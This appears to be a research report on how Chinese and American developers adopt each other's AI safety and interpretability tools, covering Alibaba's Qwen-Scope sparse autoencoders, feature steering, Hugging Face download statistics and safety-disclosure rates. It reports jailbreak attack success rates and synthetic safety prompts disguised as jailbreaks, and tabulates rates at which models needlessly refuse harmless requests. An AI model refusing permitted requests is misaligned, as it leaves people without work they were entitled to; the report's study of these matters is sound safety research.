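| Models covered | Three Gemma 2 models, one only in part | Llama-3.1-8B | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models |
| Number of SAEs | More than 400 | 256 | 544 |
| Features in total | More than 30 million | About 21 million | About 37 million |
| Positions in each layer | Residual stream, attention, MLP, transcoder | The same four | Residual stream only |
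| Selection of features | JumpReLU | TopK, then JumpReLU | TopK |

Alibaba presents the suite as a set of development tools and demonstrates four applications: steering, evaluation, data preparation and training.

Steering means changing a model's activations while it writes. To find a feature for Chinese, for example, the team compares each feature's average activation on Chinese text and on other text. It then adds the feature's direction, *d*, to the activations, *h*:

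*h*′ = *h* + α*d*

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. In one example, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, and suppressing feature 6159 removed the Chinese text. In another, strengthening feature 36398 changed a story from modern to classical Chinese. The team gives no success rates for steering, so these two selected examples show only that steering can work.

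For evaluation, the team used features to look for redundant benchmarks. If a benchmark's later questions activate few new features, many of its questions probably test the same abilities. Across 17 benchmarks, a redundancy measure based on this idea had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with one based on the scores of 26 model versions. The new measure takes much less work because nobody has to score the models' answers. Features can also show how much benchmarks overlap. MATH activates about 63% of the features activated by GSM8K, an easier set of school mathematics problems, but GSM8K activates only 10% of MATH's features.

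### Alibaba's safety experiments with Qwen-Scope

The data applications come closest to ordinary safety work. In one, the Qwen team turned SAE features into a simple classifier of toxic text. It used about 5,000 examples in each of 13 languages, half of them toxic, and calculated for each feature:

Δ = share of toxic texts that activate it − share of clean texts that activate it

The team kept the features with the highest Δ and labelled a text toxic if any of them became active. This method requires no training beyond the SAE itself, and users can see which feature caused each label. On English text, the best F1 score was above 90 for both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Features found with English examples worked fairly well in Russian and French, but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic. A tenth of the data was enough to reach about 99% of the original performance.

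In the other data experiment, the team wrote new safety training examples for Qwen3-8B. It began with prompts from WildJailbreak, the American dataset that Alibaba had already used with Qwen3Guard:

1. A judge model looked for features whose descriptions seemed relevant to safety.
2. The team checked which of these features the WildJailbreak prompts failed to activate.
3. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote prompts based on the missing features' descriptions, including some disguised as jailbreaks, and GPT-3.5 wrote most of the answers.
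4. The team kept a prompt only if it activated the intended feature.

The new prompts activated 99.74% of the target features. The team then trained Qwen3-8B on 50,000 general examples and various sets of safety examples. The table gives the results as percentages. Accuracy is the average of the share of harmful requests that failed and the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse.

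| Safety examples | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 3.5 | 61.75 |
| 8,000 from WildJailbreak | 22.0 | 34.5 | 71.75 |
| 120,000 from WildJailbreak | 21.0 | 21.5 | 78.75 |
| 4,000 from WildJailbreak, 4,000 synthetic without target features | 20.0 | 36.0 | 72.00 |
| 4,000 from WildJailbreak, 4,000 synthetic with target features | 24.0 | 20.5 | 77.75 |

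The Qwen team emphasises that 8,000 examples, half of them based on features, nearly matched the accuracy of 120,000 ordinary ones. But the entire accuracy gain over 8,000 WildJailbreak examples came from fewer needless refusals, while the attack success rate rose by two points. A developer who mainly wanted to block harmful answers would have little reason to prefer the new data.

Alibaba trained a model on WildJailbreak data, which is another case of uptake at the "trained with" level. The model was again an experimental version of a small Qwen3 model.

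### Using features during training

The last application uses features to correct faults during training. One fault is unexpected code-switching, in which a model slips into the wrong language. The Qwen team finds the features for that language and adds a penalty when they exceed their usual level in other languages:

*L*<sub>training</sub> = *L*<sub>prediction</sub> + λ*L*<sub>reduce</sub>

*L*<sub>prediction</sub> is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, *L*<sub>reduce</sub> is the penalty, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The method reduced code-switching by more than half in 10 of 12 comparisons on two Qwen3 models. In one comparison, Qwen3-1.7B stopped switching into Korean altogether. In the larger Qwen3-8B, switching into Chinese fell less, from 0.96% of answers to 0.66%.

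The second fault is endless repetition, which occurs so rarely in ordinary reinforcement learning that the model has few chances to learn to avoid it. The team first tried to steer models towards better answers during training, but steering could not produce correct reasoning over several steps. It then used steering to create bad examples instead, using a feature to push one answer in each group into repetition. The low reward for that answer taught the model to avoid such text.

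Repetition fell much faster with this method than without it in all three models the team tested. The largest model's score on a multilingual mathematics benchmark rose from 76.6 to 82.4. All three became slightly worse at following instructions.

The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* does not report that Alibaba trained any released model this way, so even the suite's domestic use is documented only in research.

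### Chinese researchers and Gemma Scope

Alibaba's method for code-switching grew out of work with American SAEs. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Deng, Wan and colleagues ran the same sentences in ten languages through two Gemma 2 models, using Gemma Scope, and through Llama-3.1-8B, using Llama Scope. They then calculated how much more active each feature was in one language than in the others. The team included researchers from the University of Science and Technology of China and Sichuan University.

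Some features responded mainly to one language. Feature 13788 in layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B responded strongly to Chinese and weakly to the other nine languages. The researchers removed such features by subtracting the part of the activations that pointed in each feature's direction. Removing a language's features made the model much worse at predicting text in that language but had little effect on other languages. In some layers, removing two French features together worsened French prediction by more than the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

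An Alibaba laboratory then used Gemma Scope in model training. *SASFT* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the code-switching penalty and tested it on five models. The researchers used Gemma Scope for the two Gemma 2 models and Llama Scope for Llama-3.1-8B, and trained their own SAEs for the two Qwen3 models.

With Gemma Scope's features, the penalty reduced Gemma-2-2B's switching into Korean from 3.45% of answers to 0.73%, and Gemma-2-9B's switching into Chinese from 0.78% to 0.41%. This counts as "trained with" uptake by a major Chinese company, because Google's features determined part of the training loss. But Alibaba used Google's SAEs to train Google's models rather than Alibaba's own.

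The work still influenced Alibaba's tools. Boyi Deng, Yu Wan and Baosong Yang worked on both 2025 papers and were three of the six core contributors to Qwen-Scope. The Qwen-Scope paper repeats the method and the Qwen results from *SASFT*. Alibaba's researchers therefore used Gemma Scope to develop and test methods that they also applied to Qwen.

Other Chinese work on American models is weaker evidence. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), from universities and institutes in Hong Kong and Shenzhen, studied whether SAEs with more interpretable features are also better for steering. They trained 90 new SAEs on two Gemma 2 models and one Qwen2.5 model, which does not count as uptake of Gemma Scope.

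There is less evidence that Chinese teams use SAELens or Anthropic's circuit tracer, a program that maps how features influence later features and the final answer. One likely reason is that they have alternatives. The Fudan group released Llama Scope with its own software for training, interpreting and displaying SAEs, and had already published methods for tracing circuits. The Qwen team cites Anthropic's research on how models learn to refuse, but none of its four applications uses the circuit tracer.

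### How the Chinese suites reach foreign users

Two Western projects make the Chinese suites easier to use. Neuronpedia is a website where people can browse SAE features, read descriptions of them and see texts that activate them. SAELens lets programmers load SAEs from many developers in a common format.

Neuronpedia added Qwen-Scope in May 2026, the month of its release. Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* (2026) credits the suite to Alibaba and links to Hugging Face. Visitors can browse features, but neither this page nor Neuronpedia's *Qwen3.5-27B* (2026) lets them enter their own text to see which features activate. SAELens offers more of the suite. It has the SAEs for Qwen3.5-27B, and Decode Research's *qwen3-30b-a3b-base* also lists SAEs with 131,072 features per layer for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

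These listings show that the suites are available abroad, but like Mozilla.ai's support for Qwen3Guard, they do not show actual use. Papers that report experiments with the features provide better evidence.

Llama Scope appears in several of these papers, usually beside Gemma Scope. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) follows features from one layer to the next. Its main experiments use Gemma Scope, and an appendix repeats some of them with Llama Scope and Neuronpedia's descriptions. The results were broadly similar, so the findings are less likely to depend on one model or set of SAEs. One difference led the researchers to suspect that their SAEs for Gemma's attention layers were poorly trained.

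*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) used both suites to steer models when their stored knowledge conflicts with the text they are given. The researchers used Gemma Scope for Gemma-2-9B, Llama Scope for Llama-3.1-8B and SAEs from EleutherAI for the older Llama-3-8B. To decide how strongly to steer the first two models, they looked up each feature's largest recorded activation on Neuronpedia.

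*Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) used a Llama Scope SAE for a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The researchers wanted to find features connected with reasoning and strengthen them on mathematics problems. They chose this model partly because an SAE already existed for it, so published suites can influence which models people study.

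Qwen-Scope is newer, but a November 2026 experiment made detailed use of it. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B. The model answered 235 correctly, got 402 wrong and refused 147. Kazei looked for directions in the activations that would turn wrong answers into refusals, and found one using Qwen-Scope and two using other methods.

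Strengthening the Qwen-Scope feature changed the most likely first word from an answer to the start of a refusal in all 30 wrong answers tested. But with any of the three directions, only about a third of the texts were real refusals. In the rest, the model began as if to refuse and then answered anyway. This limits the feature's value as a safety control, although the feature helps show how a refusal begins.

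These papers show that researchers outside the Fudan and Qwen teams use the Chinese suites, but not that Western companies have adopted them. Kazei worked in a personal capacity, and the other experiments were on small downloadable models.

### Why an SAE fits only one model

The most obvious obstacle is activation size. Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 activation values per token and Qwen3.5-27B has 5,120, so a Gemma Scope encoder cannot process the Qwen model's activations.

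Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B both have activation vectors with 4,096 values, so a Llama Scope SAE could run on Qwen3-8B. But its output would be meaningless, because each model learns its own way of representing information during training. A direction that represents Chinese text in one model may represent nothing in particular in the other.

New versions of a model create the same problem. A community project, *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, covers a newer Qwen model that has the same number of layers and activation values as Qwen3.5-27B. The project's developers still trained 64 new SAEs, each on 110 million tokens of programming text. They wanted features for code, so the new model was probably not their only reason for training new SAEs.

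Fine-tuned versions of a model are a partial exception, since fine-tuning usually changes a model much less than the original training did. Llama Scope trained its SAEs on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and then tested them on the chat version. In one test, replacing a middle layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction increased the model's text-prediction loss by 0.162 for the base version and 0.090 for the chat version. The paper warns that the smaller increase may mean only that the chat data were less sensitive to reconstruction errors.

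Kazei's experiment also used a feature from a base model's SAE in a chat model. Alibaba trained its SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B on the base version, but the refusal feature that Kazei took from Qwen-Scope still worked in the chat version. One working feature does not show that the rest of the SAE fits the chat version, so a user would still have to check before relying on a base model's SAE to study a chatbot.

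This matters for Qwen-Scope because it covers seven models, and Alibaba used the chat version of only one, Qwen3.5-27B. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes separate SAEs that another Alibaba unit has since trained for the chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The unit used the new features to steer the models towards refusal. If one part of Alibaba could not simply reuse another's SAEs, an American company with an unrelated model is even less likely to be able to.

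A finding from one model's SAEs can hold in another model even when the SAE weights can't be reused there. Earlier research on Gemma 2 had found features that distinguish people and things a model knows about from those it doesn't. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino used an SAE for Qwen3.6-27B to look for the same pattern. The best feature separated known from unknown names with a score of 0.814, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An ordinary linear classifier scored 0.887, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Vicentino therefore reproduced the Gemma finding in a Chinese model, though the SAE did no better than the much simpler classifier.

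Developers can also use one model's SAE to select or create training text for another model. *Follow the Features* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2, Google's newer suite, to choose training examples for Llama and Qwen models. The examples are ordinary text, so any model can learn from them. However, the four most important features were hard to interpret. Neuronpedia lists three of them as responding to details such as a possessive "'s" or numbers after quotation marks, and has no description of the fourth. Only one of the four had both a description and example texts to check it against. In the other direction, a Western developer could train its own model on safety examples created with Qwen-Scope.

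### Which companies could use a foreign suite?

Llama Scope is a Chinese suite for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Meta could use it on that model without training any SAEs itself, but it has not reported doing so, and the suite does not cover Llama 4. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their main models private, so no Chinese group can train SAEs on them. Anthropic has trained its own SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI has trained its own on GPT-4.

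Western companies that build on Qwen are the most plausible corporate users of Qwen-Scope. The University of Maryland and Capital One, for instance, based versions of their DynaGuard model on Qwen3. Qwen-Scope could help such a team see what its fine-tuning had changed, if the suite covers the right base model and still fits the model well enough after fine-tuning. PolyGuard's developers could not use it in this way because they built on Qwen2.5, which the suite does not cover.

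Alibaba's terms might also discourage commercial users. The Qwen-Scope paper prohibits using interpretability tools to interfere with a model's capabilities, except for scientific research, or to produce harmful content that violates "socialist core values". Users who break these rules automatically lose their authorisation. An American company that wanted to steer a product with Qwen-Scope would have to consider whether that counts as scientific research, and Alibaba reserves the right to interpret the terms.

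## What can download counts, model trees and forks show?

Download counts show how often people and programs request a safety tool, while model trees and forks show that someone has copied or modified it. None of these records reliably identifies the users, their countries or their purposes. The smallest version of Alibaba's guard model Qwen3Guard had more than 1.3 million downloads in one month of 2026, which could have come from many thousands of users or a few automated systems. Several large studies of Hugging Face compare downloads of American and Chinese models, but none separates out safety tools.

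### How Hugging Face counts a download

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site measures a model's downloads by counting requests for selected "query files". A model usually consists of several files, so counting every request would record one user many times. The default query file is config.json, a short file that describes the model's structure, although some software libraries use other files. Both GET requests, which fetch the file, and HEAD requests, which retrieve only information about it, add to the count.

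A program can register a download on Hugging Face without fetching the model's weights, for instance when it checks whether its saved copy is up to date. In the forum thread *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, jodiak asked why a new private model had about 11 downloads when its owner had only looked at its page. A Hugging Face employee replied that loading a model with the usual Transformers command raised the counter, and that the company's hosted service used this command in the background.

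Automated jobs can repeat such requests thousands of times. Many software projects run tests whenever a programmer changes the code, and some tests load a small model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, whose tests download OPT-125M, an old model that few people use.

Caching, or keeping a local copy, can instead make download counts understate use. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of about 1,500 open language models, points out that a large deployment may count as a single download. A company could download a guard model once, store it on its own servers and check millions of conversations without contacting Hugging Face again.

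The download count on a Hugging Face model page covers the last 30 days. Programmers can also request an all-time total, but it sometimes falls. In the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a developer recorded the total for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B falling from 19.7 million to 18.0 million between 8 and 13 June 2026. Hugging Face staff called this a known issue and said they were working on it.

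Hugging Face counts dataset downloads differently from model downloads. According to its *Datasets Download Stats*, all the files that one IP address fetches from a dataset within five minutes count as one download. A script that loaded a model and a dataset 20 times in five minutes could therefore add 20 downloads to the model but only one to the dataset. Download counts for BeaverTails, a dataset, and Qwen3Guard, a model, are therefore not comparable.

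Hugging Face records the country of each request but does not show it on public model pages. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes a paid service that gives organisations a log of requests for their own models and datasets, including the country, the software that made the request, and an anonymised code for the user's account or IP address. Alibaba could buy the log for Qwen3Guard and Meta could buy it for Llama Guard, but an outside researcher could buy neither. Even in this log, a Chinese company that rents a server in Virginia would probably appear as American.

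In a review of its platform, Hugging Face (2026) reported that models and datasets are typically used most in the regions where their developers work. If this is true of guard models, a large part of Qwen3Guard's traffic may come from China or its neighbours.

### Qwen3Guard's 1.3 million downloads

On 11 June 2026, the Qwen page for Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B listed 1,334,225 downloads in the previous month. The table compares this with the counts for two American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b.

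| Guard model | Parameters | Downloads in the last month | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 1,334,225 | 11 June 2026 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 21 billion | 59,013 | 1 June 2026 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 117 billion | 5,595 | 24 August 2026 |

The larger Qwen3Guard models, Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma also belong in this comparison. But Hugging Face publicly shows only the current monthly download count, so outsiders can't look up the June 2026 counts for these models unless someone saved them at the time.

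Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B had about 23 times as many downloads as OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter model, but this does not make it 23 times as popular, because small models need little computing power and are convenient for automated tests. OpenAI's smaller model had over ten times as many downloads as its larger one, although the two counts come from different months. Lambert and Brand note that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion.

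They correct for size with a "relative adoption metric":

RAM = *D* ÷ *C*<sub>10</sub>

*D* is the number of downloads a model has received a given number of days after its release. *C*<sub>10</sub> is the number that the tenth-ranked model of similar size had received at the same age. For example, Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days and the tenth-ranked model had 500,000, so dividing the first by the second gives a score of 4.8. A fair version for guard models would need its own reference group, because developers rarely choose between a guard model and a chatbot.

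Qwen3Guard's downloads average about 44,500 a day over 30 days. That could be 44,500 people who each load the model once a day, or one company whose servers load it about 1,850 times an hour. The table lists the main possibilities and the patterns that would distinguish them in the log available to Alibaba.

| Possible source | How it adds downloads | Likely pattern in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Many separate users | Each person loads the model occasionally | Many accounts and IP addresses, with few requests from each |
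| A large service | New servers fetch or check the model when they start | Few IP addresses, with requests that follow customer demand |
| Software tests | Changes to a program's code trigger new loads | Bursts from the same software, mostly on working days |
| Repeated experiments | A researcher's script loads the model on every run | Many requests from one account over a few days |
| Crawlers and mirrors | Programs check or copy many models in turn | Regular requests from one address for many Alibaba models |

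Hugging Face could narrow the possibilities by publishing a count with repeats removed. Longpre and colleagues used internal data and counted only one download per user per day. If the same rule cut Qwen3Guard's figure to a few thousand, automated or repeated loading would best explain the original count. If most of the 1.3 million remained, the downloads would be more likely to have come from many users, although a service that used many IP addresses could produce the same result.

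Other public download counts are only weak evidence. In June 2026, *Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B*, a page by the prompt-management software company PromptLayer, listed 3.1 million downloads since the model's release in September 2025. If that total is correct, about 43% of downloads came in the latest month. A new automated system or one large customer would explain such a sudden rise better than a steady gain in users, but a popular program that added the model could also have caused it. Alternatively, the 3.1 million may be a monthly figure that PromptLayer copied on a different day, in which case the monthly count more than doubled or halved within a short period.

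By late August 2026, Qwen's Hugging Face page for the model had only nine discussion threads. Six proposed changes to the model's description or tags, one asked about unsafe categories and one advertised an unrelated model. In the remaining thread, a user reported an error when running Qwen3Guard with vLLM, which is evidence that at least one person tried to set it up on a server. The small number of threads does not rule out heavy commercial use, because a company's engineers can solve problems privately.

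### What model trees reveal

A model tree depends on a tag called "base_model", which names the model that an uploader started from. The tree for Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B leads back to Qwen3-0.6B-Base, one of Alibaba's general-purpose models. A tree can also show the versions that other people have made from a guard model.

A fine-tuned descendant of a guard model shows that someone trained the model further, which is uptake at the "trained with" level. A quantised version usually means that someone wanted to run it on cheaper hardware. A merged version combines the weights of two or more models and may no longer work as a guard model. All three show that someone had the weights and worked on them, but none shows that a product uses the result.

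Several people have published quantised copies of Qwen3Guard, including QuantFactory and Hayanie, whose copies are both called *Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B-GGUF*. GGUF is a file format for running models on ordinary computers. Hayanie's copy had six downloads in a month, while ShahzebKhoso's copy of the 8-billion-parameter version, *Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B*, had 153. There are similar copies of American guard models, such as tensorblock's *Llama-Guard-3-8B-GGUF*, which had 38 monthly downloads in April 2025.

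There may be even fewer users than downloads. Hugging Face counts each GGUF file separately, and Hayanie offers the model at three levels of compression. If each level is one file, two people who downloaded all three would account for all six downloads.

A developer can publish a descendant of a model without deploying it, as AMAImedia's *Qwen3 8B Guard Gen NOESIS AWQ INT4* (2026) shows. AMAImedia, which makes dubbing software, compressed the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in less than an hour and applied the same process to three other Qwen3 models. According to the description, the dubbing system does not use the guard model directly, and safety filtering belongs to a later phase of the project. Someone who saw only the model tree might wrongly conclude that AMAImedia had deployed Qwen3Guard.

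Model trees can also omit links. scikit-plots' *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* is a copy of OpenAI's guard model, but its tree lists OpenAI's general-purpose model, gpt-oss-20b, as the base model. The original guard model has the same entry, so the uploader probably copied OpenAI's tag along with the files. The copy would then appear beside the original as another descendant of gpt-oss-20b, and a search for the guard model's descendants would miss it.

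Some uploaders leave out the tag that identifies the original model, or mention the original only in the description. Companies can also keep their modified versions private. A personal account, Tonycoder11, published a model under the same name as Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B*. Downloads of that version don't add to the count for Alibaba's model.

Copies from third parties can attract far more downloads than these examples. Longpre and colleagues found that, among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the group lmstudio-community received 16.4% of all downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek and 4.6% for Qwen. The group repackages other developers' models for LM Studio, a program for running models on personal computers. LM Studio also publishes its own counts, which showed about 8,200 downloads for its *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* in August 2026. Adding that number to Hugging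 Face's could count some downloads twice if LM Studio fetched the files from Hugging Face.

A descendant is evidence of cross-border uptake only if its uploader's country is known. Longpre and colleagues located organisations by following links on Hugging Face to their websites and using the location of their headquarters. They did not assign countries to individuals, partly to protect their privacy. Usernames such as Hayanie and Tonycoder11, or a person's name or language, would be a poor guide to where someone works. A stated employer is better evidence, but employees also upload models as a hobby.

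### GitHub forks and stars

On GitHub, a star is a public bookmark and a fork is a copy of a project under another account. GitHub links each fork to the original, so forks can be traced much like the models in a model tree. People fork projects to suggest corrections, keep a backup or build their own version. They can also download the code without forking it, which leaves no public link.

A fork's value as evidence of uptake depends on what the project contains. Alibaba's GitHub page *Qwen3Guard* directs users to Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese site for sharing models, to download the weights. Forking the GitHub project therefore copies instructions and supporting files but not the guard model. A fork of the red-teaming kit garak or AISafetyLab contains the working tool. But people can also install garak from PyPI, so a low fork count would not mean that few people use it.

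Changes made to a fork are better evidence of uptake than the fork itself. If a Chinese company's official account forked garak and added support for the company's own chatbot, the new code would suggest that the company was preparing to test the chatbot with an American tool. An unchanged fork by an employee would show little more than interest. GitHub users can list a location and employer on their profiles, but both are optional and may be out of date.

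Stars are weaker evidence because people can give one with a single click, without using the software. Hugging Face's "likes" have the same weakness, and the company warns that they do not always reflect usage. PromptLayer recorded 73 likes for Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, about one for every 18,000 downloads in the month to 11 June. Automated systems don't normally click "like", but most people who download a model don't either.

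### Studies of American and Chinese models

In large studies, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads, but the figures vary widely. Longpre and colleagues studied 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. They removed repeated downloads by the same user on the same day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. For their main comparisons, they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because many of those downloads came from outdated software.

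Lambert and Brand tracked prominent language models from November 2023 to March 2026. They filtered out unusual spikes in the older data but did not limit each user to one download a day. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) used a public dashboard based on the Longpre study. The dashboard's data are less precise than the study's because the public counts include repeated downloads.

| Study | Downloads counted | Chinese share | American share |
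|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Models created from August 2024 to August 2025, without daily repeats | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Hugging Face | The year before March 2026 | 41% | Not stated |
| Praas and colleagues | Recent models downloaded in 2025 | Over 45% | Not stated |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |

The last row follows from Lambert and Brand's totals of 1.15 billion Chinese and 723 million American downloads, out of 2.04 billion. The shares in that row are higher partly because Lambert and Brand left out individual uploaders and online communities, which received 57.6% of recent downloads in the Longpre study. Many models from these groups are adaptations of Chinese or American ones, so the national shares also depend on whether researchers credit a download to the adapter or the original developer.

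Counts of derived models vary in the same way. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, or more than 200,000 counting every model with a Qwen tag. Constellation Research quotes a later Hugging Face report that gives 151,448 for Qwen and 82,506 for Google. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 for Qwen in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

Alibaba also claimed more than 3 billion downloads in six months. Fortune compared this with Hugging Face's 2026 figures of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Lambert and Brand recorded 153.6 million Qwen downloads in February 2026, or about 920 million over six months at that rate. Alibaba's figure may be higher because downloads have grown quickly since then, or because it included more models or downloads from other websites.

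Lambert and Brand defend downloads as a rough measure because other data show the same trend. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, Chinese models' share of the text processed by leading open models rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. Longpre and colleagues considered OpenRouter unreliable because its range of customers and models is narrow. Its figures would also be of little use for studying guard models, because Lambert and Brand had data for only the ten most-used open models each month.

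None of these studies reports separate totals for safety tools. Lambert and Brand focused on general language models, partly because small classifiers can dominate download figures while having little influence on technology. Longpre and colleagues sorted models by type, such as text generation or text classification, but had no category for safety. Hugging Face lists Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B under text generation, the same label it uses for chatbots, so a search limited to classifiers would miss it.

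Counts of models derived from Qwen can include American guard models such as DynaGuard as well as Alibaba's own Qwen3Guard, so they can't show how many developers use Chinese safety tools.

A researcher could fill part of this gap by listing safety tools by hand and looking them up in the download history that Longpre and colleagues released. The history covers the period when Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma appeared, but it ends in August 2025, a month before Alibaba released Qwen3Guard. Later comparisons would require regular snapshots of each tool's page. The results would still not show how many of a tool's downloads came from the other country.

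### ModelScope and mirrors

Hugging Face's download count excludes downloads from ModelScope, which makes it especially unreliable for measuring the use of American safety tools in China. If a company in Hangzhou downloaded Llama Guard from ModelScope and put it into a product, Meta's count on Hugging Face would not change. A low number of recorded downloads from China would therefore be weak evidence that Chinese developers avoid American guard models.

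Alibaba offers Qwen3Guard on both sites, so some of its Chinese users probably never appear in Hugging Face's figures. The 1.3 million downloads may therefore come disproportionately from outside China, but Chinese developers use Hugging Face too, and nobody outside Hugging Face can tell how the total splits between Chinese and foreign users.

Mirrors, websites that reproduce Hugging Face's pages or files, also leave gaps in the download data. A mirror that stores its own copy of a model can request it from Hugging Face once and then supply it to thousands of people. A mirror that passes each request on to Hugging Face may preserve the count but hide the users' locations, because the requests would come from the mirror's address.

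Adding ModelScope's downloads to Hugging Face's would give a fuller total only if both sites counted downloads the same way. Even then, someone who downloaded a tool from both sites would be counted twice. To measure uptake in China, a researcher would need figures from both sites that exclude repeated and automated requests, and would need to know which countries the remaining users were in.

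## How much adoption goes undisclosed?

Nobody knows how much adoption goes undisclosed, but it could be a great deal. Nine leading Chinese developers have published safety test results for only 31 of 857 models, according to an October 2026 count by SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California. The leading American companies publish more about risk but often don't say which tools they used. A lack of public statements is therefore weak evidence that developers in either country have avoided the other's safety tools.

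### SemiAnalysis's count

SemiAnalysis reviewed models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). It counted a release as disclosed only if it could match a published safety result to that model. The table uses the totals in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The second and third rows are calculated by subtraction.

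| What the developer published | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A result only after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no result for the specific model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure that SemiAnalysis could find | 813 | 94.9% |

Of the 31 published results, 22 appeared after release day, so someone who read only the documents issued that day would miss them. DeepSeek-R1's safety results, for example, appeared months after the model.

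The rule excludes a company's general promise to red-team all its models, because that is not a result. But it would count a single percentage from unnamed in-house questions, so some of the 31 releases may not name any tool.

Counting every release equally probably makes disclosure look rarer than it is for the most important models. The nine companies average about 95 releases each, which suggests that the list includes many sizes and versions of the same models. Suppose a developer releases a model in six sizes, each with a base and a chat version, and publishes results only for the largest chat version. Its disclosure rate is one in 12, or 8%, even though it has published results for its flagship. The low rate still matters to people who download a smaller version, which may behave differently.

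The totals also combine nine very different companies, and one or two of them could account for most of the 31 results. SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese developers, so the United States has no matching figure. Applying the same rule to every small model from Google, Meta and Microsoft might also produce a low percentage.

### The arithmetic of missing disclosure

The count makes it possible to estimate how many cases of uptake would be visible. If developers' use of Western tools is unrelated to whether they publish results, then:

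visible cases = 857 × *u* × (31 ÷ 857) × *n* = 31 × *u* × *n*

Here *u* is the share of all releases that developers tested with a Western tool, and *n* is the share of published results that name the tool.

| Share tested with a Western tool | Actual cases | Visible if every result names its tool | Visible if half do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 430 | About 15 | About 8 |
| 10% | About 86 | About 3 | 1 or 2 |

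Even if Chinese developers had tested half of their models with Western tools, a researcher would find only about 15 cases and could easily wrongly conclude that such testing was rare.

Estimating the true number from the visible cases is also difficult. Suppose a researcher reads all 31 sets of results and finds three that name a Western tool. If the 31 were a random sample of all releases, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 2% to 26%, or from about 17 to 220 releases. Without that assumption, the true number could be anywhere from 3 to 829, because the developers of the other 826 releases might all have used a Western tool or might never have used one.

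DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 are the documented cases of Chinese developers testing a major model with Western tools. If both are among the 31, the documented share is about 6%, but the other 29 may include undisclosed cases.

There are several reasons to doubt that disclosure and use are unrelated:

- Developers who publish results often write for foreign readers, who recognise HarmBench more readily than a Chinese test. This would make Western tools more common among the 31 releases than among the rest.
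- A developer may keep a bad result private. If Western red-teaming kits find more failures than in-house questions do, their results would be missing more often.
- Developers probably test flagship models more thoroughly than minor versions and publish more about them.
- The count goes back to 2021, before Llama Guard, HarmBench or PyRIT existed. Developers could not have used these tools before launching their earliest models.

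The first of these alone could produce a large error. Suppose developers used Western tools on 60% of the 31 disclosed releases but on only 10% of the other 826. The true number would be about 102 releases (19 + 83). A researcher who applied the 60% to all 857 would estimate 514, about five times the true number.

### How Western developers compare

Two indices compare disclosure in both countries. The first, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point if the company had disclosed the information. It assessed one flagship model per company, which avoids SemiAnalysis's problem with minor versions.

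Only four of the 13 companies in the index had evaluated their model's risks before release and published the results with the model: Anthropic, OpenAI, IBM and Israel's AI21 Labs. The first three are among the index's nine American companies. Neither of its two Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had done this. Only IBM published the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat its risk evaluation.

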